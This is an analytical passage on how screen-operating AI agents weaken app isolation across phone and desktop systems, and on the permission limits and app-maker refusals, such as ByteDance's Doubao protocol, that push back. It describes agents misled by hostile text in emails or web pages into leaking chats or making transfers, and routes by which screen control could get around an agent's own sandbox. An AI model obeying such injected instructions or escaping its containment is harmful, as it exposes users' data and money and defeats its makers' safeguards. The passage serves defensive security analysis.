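The limit on input came with Windows Vista. Before that, as Google Project Zero (2026) explains, any process on a user's desktop could control any other program's windows. If a system service displayed a window, a user with limited rights could manipulate it and perhaps gain the service's privileges. Vista gave each process an integrity level, and Windows now blocks programs from controlling the windows of programs at a higher level. But according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, the block doesn't affect messages between programs at the same level. The game and the bank app normally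 both run at "medium", so the game can press the bank app's "Pay" button.

UAC's own prompt has stronger protection. Other programs can't simulate the user's input there, according to Microsoft's guidance for accessibility developers, so the guarantee holds against an ordinary agent. Assistive programs can access higher-privilege windows and protected dialogs if they declare that they need to and are digitally signed. By default, they must also be in a folder that normally only administrators can change. A commercial agent could meet these conditions too, because a signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the program helps disabled people.

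Windows has privacy switches for location, the camera and the microphone, but they have mostly not applied to desktop programs. Microsoft's *Windows desktop apps and privacy* explains that these programs don't use the permission prompts that apply to Store apps. A program that installs a driver may be able to bypass Windows' controls and use the camera directly. For most other personal data, the only sure protection Microsoft offers is not to install or use the program.

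Microsoft is changing this by giving each desktop app its own camera, microphone and location permissions, which it introduced in a test version released in August (*Windows 11 Insider Experimental Preview Build 26340.9233*, 2026). Previously, one switch covered all desktop apps. Huculak reported in October that the controls had reached the Beta channel, a later stage of testing (*Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade*, 2026). They don't cover files. Microsoft has promised phone-style prompts for those too, but gave no date (*Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*, 2026).

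#### Sandboxed Windows apps

Some Windows apps run in an AppContainer, a sandbox that limits them to the resources they have permission to use. If the game ran in one, it couldn't open the chat app's files directly. But apps packaged in Microsoft's MSIX format don't always get this protection. According to Microsoft's overview of the format, they can also run at "full trust", with the same permissions as any desktop program. Full trust is the default for older programs that developers convert with Microsoft's packaging tool.

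The 2023 preview let developers run traditional programs in an AppContainer. Such a program needs the user's consent before it can use the camera or open their documents. Selecting a file in a dialog also counts as consent, so an agent's click there may cause the same problem as on a Mac.

### What a Linux program can do without asking

An ordinary Linux program can also read its user's files, including chat histories, browser profiles and the keys that log the user in to other computers. Whether it can capture the screen depends on the display system.

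X11, the older display system on Linux, lets any program that connects to it capture the screen, monitor the keyboard, read the clipboard and send clicks to other windows. The game could therefore press "Pay" under X11 as easily as on Windows.

Most large Linux distributions now use a newer system, Wayland, by default. A Wayland program can normally read only its own windows, and it can read the clipboard only while it has focus. To capture the screen or control other apps, it usually has to go through a portal, a system service that first prompts the user for permission. Some smaller desktops, however, let any program take screenshots without a prompt.

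Wayland doesn't protect files, which weakens its protection of the screen. A malicious program can edit the user's startup files so that its code loads inside other programs at the next login. Sandboxed packages such as Flatpaks can prevent this, but many of them request access to the user's whole home folder.

### Subtracting what programs could already do

An agent removes isolation only where it can do something that an ordinary program couldn't. Let *P* be everything an ordinary program can do on a system without asking, and let *S* be everything that screen and input access makes possible. The isolation that the agent removes is

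*S* \ *P*,

meaning whatever is in *S* but not in *P*. If the agent also has the rights of an ordinary program, its total reach is

*P* ∪ *S*.

*P* varies a lot between systems. This table shows what an ordinary program can do without asking, assuming that it isn't sandboxed on macOS, Windows or Linux:

| System | Read other apps' files | Capture the screen | Read the clipboard | Send input to other apps |
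|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | No | No | Only with focus | No |
| iOS | No | No | Only if the user pastes or has allowed it | No |
| macOS | Some, outside protected folders and containers | No | Yes | No |
| Windows | Yes | Yes, unless a window opts out | Yes | Yes, except to higher-privilege windows |
| Linux with X11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linux with Wayland | Yes | Usually no | Usually only with focus | Usually no |

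*S* varies much less. Once an agent has access to the screen and input, it can read what other apps display, press their buttons, and paste from the clipboard to see what is on it. Subtracting the first table from this leaves:

| System | Other apps' data | Screen | Clipboard | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Whatever the apps display | Every app it can open | Whatever it can paste and read | Control of those apps |
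| iOS, through Apple's developer tools | Whatever the apps display | Every app it can open | Whatever it can paste and read | Control of those apps |
| macOS | Protected data that apps display | Every app | Nothing | Control of other apps |
| Windows | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Linux with X11 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Linux with Wayland | Little, since files are already open | Whatever the user shares | Whatever it can paste and read | Control of other apps |

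On Windows and X11, the agent gains nothing in any column of the table because any program there could already do what the agent does. On Android, an agent that uses an accessibility service gains something in every column. Computer Control reduces that gain by limiting the agent to a few apps, but only if the strict policy is on.

Macs fall between Windows and phones. Programs can read the clipboard and many files without permission, much as on Windows, but TCC requires permission to read the screen or control other apps, as on a phone. Linux with Wayland also combines the two, with phone-like rules for the screen and traditional desktop rules for files.

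As expected, agents therefore remove more isolation on phones than on Windows and X11, and the same is mostly true for Macs and Wayland. But this comparison depends on how much each desktop already restricts ordinary programs, which is changing, and each new restriction gives an agent something else to get around. For example, if Windows adds the file prompts that Microsoft has promised, an agent could get around them by opening documents in other programs, as it can on a Mac.

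### Files and a command line

An agent can usually reach more on a desktop. Many desktop agents can run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can copy files, install software or delete a folder. Anthropic's Claude Code first looks for a dedicated connection to the service it needs, then tries a shell command or its browser tool if either suits the task, and uses the screen last.

A shell makes a mistake or an attack much faster. A chat history might take hours to scroll through on a phone, but if it were in an unencrypted file on a Windows PC, one command could copy it in seconds. A command could also install a program that starts whenever the user logs in and keeps running after the user removes the agent. On a phone, turning off the agent's accessibility access ends its control, unless the agent has already given another app access.

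A phone agent can still be as dangerous as a desktop agent. Phones hold bank apps and receive one-time codes, and the Taiwanese trojan emptied accounts without a shell. Some people do all their banking on a phone and use a laptop only for games. The comparison here is between what an agent can reach on a typical phone and on a typical desktop, which holds all of the user's work files.

Agent makers can also give an agent fewer rights than an ordinary program has. In a coding example in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the user's session, but its commands can run in containers that restrict their access to files and the network. *P* is then smaller for those commands than for an ordinary program.

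Screen control can undo some of this protection. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code's screen control, unlike its sandboxed shell, works on the user's actual desktop. The approval prompt includes warnings that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file, and that controlling a terminal is equivalent to having a shell. If the sandbox keeps the agent's commands out of a folder, the agent may still be able to open that folder in Finder once the user approves the app, which would bypass a restriction that the agent's own maker added. The same could happen on Windows, although the table lists no loss of isolation there.

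### Access that programs never used

An agent on a Windows PC can add risk that the subtraction misses, because the subtraction counts only what programs *can* do. A text editor has always been able to delete the user's documents, but if it opens a message that tells the reader to delete them, it only displays the message. The existing access was harmless because no program was likely to use it to follow such an instruction. An agent with the same rights might do so, as phone agents often have in tests.

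The risk also grows with the amount of text the agent reads. Suppose a user has 50 programs, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of turning malicious this year. The chance that at least one does is about 0.5%. Over the same year, an agent reads 1,000 emails and web pages from strangers. If one in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction and the agent follows such instructions one time in ten, each text also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing harm. But there are 20 times as many texts as programs, so the chance that at least one causes harm is nearly 10%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse, but they show how an agent can become the largest risk on a computer without having more access than the programs around it.

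Defenders of the desktop model can reply that it has always relied on people choosing trustworthy programs. Microsoft still advises users to install apps only from sources they trust. On this view, choosing an agent from a reputable company is the same precaution users take with a word processor, which also opens files from strangers.

Choosing an agent carefully protects the user from a trojan that poses as an agent and from a company that would misuse the screenshots. A good developer can also make the agent harder to mislead. But the user chooses once, when they install the agent, and neither they nor an honest company can know then whether the emails it will read next month are safe.

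The word processor comparison also favors stronger limits. Word documents can contain macros, small programs that attackers have long used to spread malware. Microsoft restricted macros instead of relying on people to choose a better word processor. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and since 2022 Word has blocked macros in those files by default. This works because Word can display a document without running its macros. An agent can't block hostile instructions the same way, because they are part of the text it has to interpret. If the agent then types such an instruction into a terminal as a command, Windows receives it as ordinary typing, with no mark showing that it came from the internet.

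Windows could also limit what a misled agent can do by taking away some of its rights, but a screen-operating agent needs those rights to do its job. Programs in an AppContainer, for example, run at low integrity, which Microsoft presents as a way to limit the damage if an attacker takes one over. An agent at that level couldn't click in the user's ordinary apps, because Windows would block its input to any program at medium integrity. A browser, by contrast, can give up most of its rights and still show web pages.

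Microsoft no longer relies on trust alone for agents. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that agents should be able to work without "the full authority of the user's session". One method gives an agent a separate session under its own account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, much as Android gave every app its own user ID. The first version of this method supports only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it doesn't yet suit an agent that needs to operate apps. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that the broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers, had become generally available.

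An agent in its own session can't capture the user's chat window, so it can't copy the messages if misled. It also can't find the booking code in the chat unless the user gives it another way into the account.

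## Limits put back around the agent

Most current products take a less drastic approach than a separate Windows session. They let the agent work in the user's own apps but restrict which ones it can use. The user, an employer, the agent's maker or an app's developer may set the limit. A limit enforced only by the agent's own software gives no protection if that software is malicious.

### Limits in the operating system

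Computer Control restricts an assistant to a list of up to six target apps. With the strict policy on, Android enforces that list even if a stranger's message has misled the assistant into looking for the bank app.

The assistant proposes the list of apps, and the dialog that utzcoz found has no button for removing one, so a user who objects to a single app apparently has to refuse the whole session. Google has promised that later in 2026 users will be able to turn on Gemini's automation for specific apps in settings. It hasn't explained whether Android or Gemini will enforce those choices. If only Gemini does, another manufacturer's assistant could ignore them.

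Android 17 blocks automation in work profiles without relying on the user's judgment. Google says administrators can turn off automation elsewhere on company-owned phones with an existing policy for streaming apps to nearby devices. The same policy therefore seems to control both, so a company may have to give up app streaming to keep agents out. The work-profile block also makes agents less useful to employees, since an agent can't fetch a booking code from a work email.

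Google's other protections depend more on Gemini or on the user's attention. Google designed Gemini to ask before it buys anything, and a notification that the user can't dismiss stays on the screen while Gemini works. Android's Privacy Dashboard will also show which assistants were active and which apps they used, but only for the last 24 hours. A user could see that an assistant had opened the bank app, but not what it read there.

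### Limits in the agent's own software

On a Mac, the accessibility and screen-recording consents cover every app, so the makers of Codex and Claude Code added their own app approvals. The macOS consents control whether Codex can see and click at all, while Codex prompts the user for approval before it uses a particular app. The user can choose "Always allow" and remove the app from that list later. OpenAI says that Codex sees only the apps the user allows, but still advises people to keep sensitive apps closed.

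Approvals in Claude Code expire when the session ends. Claude Code hides the other visible apps when Claude starts controlling the screen and restores them when Claude finishes its turn. A screenshot of the airline app therefore shouldn't include a chat window open beside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also leaves its own terminal window out of screenshots, so the text of its approval prompts never reaches the model.

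Codex can't operate terminals or its own app. Claude Code lets the user approve a terminal after a warning, but Claude can then only click in it. Claude is also limited to clicking in code editors, and it can only view browsers and trading platforms. It gets full control of any other app the user approves, including Finder and System Settings, which have their own warnings.

Click-only access prevents the most obvious attack, typing a command. But a code editor usually has a button that runs the open program. If Claude had written that program with its other tools, one click might run it outside the sandbox that confines Claude's shell commands. Codex's ban is cruder but allows fewer cases like this.

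With view-only access, Claude can't submit a web form through screen control, but it can still read the user's webmail and type what it finds into another approved app. Anthropic also offers a separate tool for automating web tasks, Claude in Chrome, so the view-only rule limits only one of the ways Claude can use the web.

How well these limits work against misleading text depends on which part of the agent applies them. A model chooses each action, and ordinary program code carries it out. If the code checks every action against the approved apps, a misled model cannot open an unapproved bank app, however often it tries. A rule only in the model's instructions is much weaker, as the tests of warnings in *MobileWorldSafety* showed. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe app approval as a firm condition, which suggests that their code enforces it.

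Neither company's approvals would help if an attacker took over the agent's program, because macOS has already given that program access to every app. Android's strict policy would still work, since the check runs outside the assistant.

| Limit | Who chooses it | What enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Control's target list | The assistant proposes, the user approves | Android, if the strict policy is on | One session |
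| Block on work profiles | Google | Android | Permanently |
| Planned per-app settings for Gemini | The user | Not yet clear | Until the user changes it |
| Codex's app approvals | The user | Codex | Until the user removes the app, if they chose "Always allow" |
| Codex's ban on terminals | OpenAI | Codex | Permanently |
| Claude Code's app approvals | The user | Claude Code | One session |
| Claude Code's view-only and click-only rules | Anthropic | Claude Code | Permanently |

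### Counting pairs of apps

One rough way to measure how much isolation a target list restores is to count pairs of apps. Direction matters, because moving text from the chat app to the airline app is different from moving it back. Isolation among *n* apps therefore separates

*n*(*n* − 1)

ordered pairs. A session with *k* target apps opens

*k*(*k* − 1)

of them. With 100 apps and six targets, the agent can move data across 6 × 5 = 30 pairs out of 100 × 99 = 9,900, or about 0.3%. An agent with an accessibility service could connect all 9,900.

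A short list keeps nearly all the apps apart, and small increases matter more than they seem to. Twelve targets would open 132 pairs, over four times as many as six. View-only access helps too, because an app that the agent can only read can't receive anything. If *v* of the *k* apps are view-only, the number of open pairs falls to

(*k* − *v*)(*k* − 1).

With two view-only apps among the six, that is 20 instead of 30.

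But the count treats every pair as equally important. A session with a password manager and a chat app opens two pairs, the same number as a session with a calculator and a weather app, even though moving text from the password manager to the chat app could lose the user every account they have. The count also treats a browser as one app, even if the user has logged in to their email, bank and employer there. An agent can carry text from one of those sites to another without adding to the total.

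The calculation also assumes that the agent forgets everything between sessions. Suppose it runs ten sessions, each with six new apps. Without memory, it opens 10 × 30 = 300 pairs. With memory, it can also carry data from each session into every later one. There are 45 pairs of sessions, and each adds 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of apps, or 1,620 in all, which brings the total to 1,920. If the agent later returned to all 60 apps, it could reach 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairs, more than a third of the phone's total, while still targeting no more than six apps per session.

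Agent makers treat memory as a useful feature. 董 (2026), in *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择*, reports that the consumer version of ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant includes local memory. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) adds that the assistant can search photos, messages and notes. Even an agent with no memory can carry data between sessions through the apps it uses. If it saves a home address in a notes app during one session and works in that app again the next day, it can read the address then too.

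### The Doubao phone

None of these limits gives the developer of a target app a say. Android's Computer Control guide describes no way for an app to opt out. In China, app makers and ByteDance have been fighting over this for a year.

ByteDance introduced the Doubao assistant in December 2025 on a preview phone, the Nubia M153. Users soon reported that running WeChat through the assistant produced an error about an abnormal login environment and logged them out, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) describes failed logins, repeated checks that the user was human, and crashes in apps including the shopping site Taobao and the ticket seller Damai.

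Some app makers may not have targeted the phone specifically. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* reports that a WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and the assistant might have triggered existing security controls. This is plausible because such controls look for software that imitates a person. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) gives the same explanation for the warnings. ByteDance then withdrew automation from financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity.

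The preview phone still found enthusiastic users. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 reports in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026) that tens of thousands were sold and that 90% of the most used apps came to support the assistant. The 90% figure probably means that the assistant worked in those apps, not that their developers had agreed to it.

#### The Screen Automation Execution Protocol

ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, with phone control still in beta. The Nubia NaviX Ultra, which comes with the assistant, went on sale two days later. At the same time, ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which gives developers a formal way to refuse or restrict the assistant.

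SAEP lets a developer forbid all automation, or forbid only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content. It also allows separate rules for particular pages and actions. A shopping app could let the assistant search for products but not delete an order or collect a daily reward.

According to 中国企业家杂志, a policy module decides on each operation using the agent's identity, the phone's basic security rules, the developer's declaration and the user's authorization. The phone enforces the decision at the system functions the agent needs, so the limit doesn't rely only on the agent restricting its own actions. A log records which agent requested the operation, when and on which screen, which rule applied, and the result.

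If SAEP works as ByteDance describes, it resembles Computer Control's target list more than Codex's approvals, because the system itself refuses disallowed actions. But ByteDance wrote the protocol and builds the assistant with the phone's manufacturer, so an app maker that distrusts both companies has little reason to trust the enforcement.

SAEP began with a 30-day notice period, during which the assistant operated only the phone's system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. M153 owners lost features they already used. Several told 中国企业家杂志 that they had become used to having the AI order food and call cars, and no longer liked doing it by hand.

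The conflict with app makers resumed before the 30 days were over. On the evening of 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance's team replied that the assistant had performed no operations on Tencent's game systems. The cause is still unconfirmed, but if that reply is accurate, the game was reacting to the phone itself, and leaving the agent idle did not prevent the logouts. Tencent Games prohibits unauthorized third-party software, plug-ins and systems (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*).

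#### The October refusals

The notice period ended on 14 October, and ByteDance published the list of apps that had refused. 吕 and Yicai Global counted 151, while 极客公园 reports that ByteDance updated the list twice that day and ended with 155. The list includes WeChat, Taobao, the payment app Alipay, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China Merchants Bank and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. The phone's owner can still operate all of them by hand.

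A few companies account for most of the refusals. In 快科技's *央视评豆包手机遭上百款App拒绝* (2026), 66 of the 155 apps belong to Tencent and its affiliates and 23 to Alibaba and its affiliates, or 57% in total. Adding Kuaishou, a short-video company, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, brings the share to 74%.

The 155 apps on the list are a small share of the millions available, but they include many that people use every day. If 30 of the 100 apps on a phone refuse, the assistant can still connect 70 × 69 = 4,830 of the 9,900 pairs, so refusals by under a third of the apps block slightly more than half of the pairs. If the chat app in the booking example were WeChat, the assistant couldn't fetch the code.

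ByteDance now treats developers who hadn't replied by 14 October as willing, and is opening their apps to the assistant gradually, by level of risk. The developers can still refuse at any time, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手屏幕自动化协议公示期满，放开权限，阿里腾讯系App拒绝* (2026), and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

### Security and commercial interests

The list gives no reasons, so the motives mostly have to be inferred. 吕 suggests the concerns are private messages in chat apps, payments and refunds in shopping apps, identity checks in banking apps, and cheating in games. For DeepSeek and Kimi, 吕 points to competition, since Doubao could use a rival's app to complete a task and keep the customer.

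*AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, attributes both kinds of motive to app makers. Nobody has settled who is responsible if a compromised agent leaks data. App makers also don't want to hand their customer relationships and data to another company's AI before agreeing on terms.

In October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America restricted outside AI agents, a month after Meta launched its personal agent, Muse. Muse uses a browser in the cloud, not the customer's phone, but the banks still have to decide whether to accept an agent the customer has chosen. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let such agents log in or make transactions, although customers can still share read-only data through certain providers. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account,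 and plans to keep its restriction until it has settled who is liable for payments an AI authorizes.

The banks have also told regulators that agents might move customers' idle deposits somewhere that earns more. *拦下AI Agent，美银、花旗在提防什么？* (蔡 and 张, 2026) cites the economist Torsten Slok, who says US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, compared with 3.3% to 5% at some financial technology companies. JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' money between checking and higher-yield products.

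PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that big banks commonly let agents see accounts but not move money by themselves. This limit has a real security purpose, because it blocks the action a thief would want most. An agent with read-only access can still tell the customer about a better rate, but the customer then has to move the money, and banks profit when customers don't get around to it.

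### Silence as consent

*ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* (Hsiao, 2026) presents the new phone as a move toward permission, a description that fits the notice period better than the period after it. A columnist in 虎嗅's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026) compares ByteDance to a neighbor who walks in because you didn't lock the door. The assistant still has the INJECT_EVENTS permission, and a developer who never heard about SAEP hasn't agreed to anything.

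The columnist contrasts this with the assistants from Apple, Google, Huawei and other phone makers, which call functions that developers have deliberately offered. Google's AppFunctions works that way, but its Computer Control lets Gemini operate apps whose developers have done nothing to enable it. ByteDance, by contrast, gives such developers a form to fill in.

Supporters of SAEP compare it to robots.txt, the file that lists the pages search engines shouldn't visit on a website. The comparison helps ByteDance's case, since search engines also treat a site without the file as open. But a single robots.txt file addresses all search engines, while an SAEP refusal applies only to one company's assistant. If ten companies adopted similar protocols, a developer who wanted no agents in an app would have to refuse ten times.

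Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, told 央视新闻 that a standard declaration makes negotiation easier when there are millions of apps. Zheng also argued that platforms' security controls often mistake user-authorized agents for cheating software. On this view, SAEP lets the two sides settle a conflict before users are logged out. Zheng added that SAEP would need guidance from regulators to become an industry standard.

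The default matters most for small developers because they may never answer, whereas Tencent can answer within 30 days under either rule. When a developer doesn't answer, an opt-in rule keeps users from using an agent that might have worked well with the app, while an opt-out rule lets the agent operate an app that nobody has tested with it. Opening these apps by level of risk is a reasonable compromise if ByteDance judges the risks well.

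### Refusing an agent the user has authorized

Several Chinese law scholars quoted in 中国企业家杂志 argue that the user's permission should be enough. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University reasons that an agent only assists the user or acts on their behalf, so the legal effects of its actions belong to the user. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law points to users' right to move their data from one app to another. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University warns that requiring the app's permission as well would restrict everyday use and make agents more expensive to develop.

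These arguments are strongest when an agent does what the user wanted and nobody else is affected. In a media test that 蔡 and 张 describe, Muse found a forgotten Adobe subscription on a credit card bill and helped cancel it, saving nearly $25 a month. The customer could have canceled it by hand. If a company could refuse agents at will, it could keep charging people who had forgotten to cancel.

The case for treating the user's authorization as sufficient is weaker when the agent makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University, who also thinks authorization is sufficient, adds the condition that the agent must carry out the instruction accurately. A bank can't easily tell in advance whether it will. If a stranger's message tricks the agent into making a transfer, the customer bears the loss if the transfer is treated as the customer's own act, and the bank may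 bear it if the transfer is treated as fraud. Either could reasonably want a say before the payment goes through.

A user also can't consent for other people. Someone who lets an agent read their chats exposes messages from friends who never agreed, and someone who lets an agent play a competitive game affects everyone else in the match. WeChat and Honor of Kings therefore have a better case for refusing agents than a shop that doesn't want customers to compare prices, though WeChat's owner also benefits commercially from refusing.

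On 30 October, 第一财经's *北京金融科技产业联盟联合15家机构发起倡议* (2026) reported that a Beijing financial technology alliance and 15 organizations, including ICBC, Bank of China, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, had launched a joint initiative opposing screen reading, simulated taps and automated control in financial apps without the financial institution's explicit authorization. Any screenshot or recording would also have to follow the app's security policy. The initiative isn't a law, and eight of the 15 organizations are banks, a brokerage or an insurer with their own interests to protect.

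A bank that could reliably identify agents would have options besides accepting or refusing all of them. In August, China's payment association, guided by the central bank, issued guidelines that include a "know your agent" mechanism. One aim of the mechanism is to prevent unauthorized transactions, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026).

An app that blocked only particular actions would give users more of the help they want than one that refused the agent altogether. Under SAEP, a bank could let Doubao check whether an airline refund had arrived but not make transfers. The bank would still have to accept that a screenshot showing the customer's balance might reach a model service. ICBC and China Merchants Bank are on the October list of refusals.
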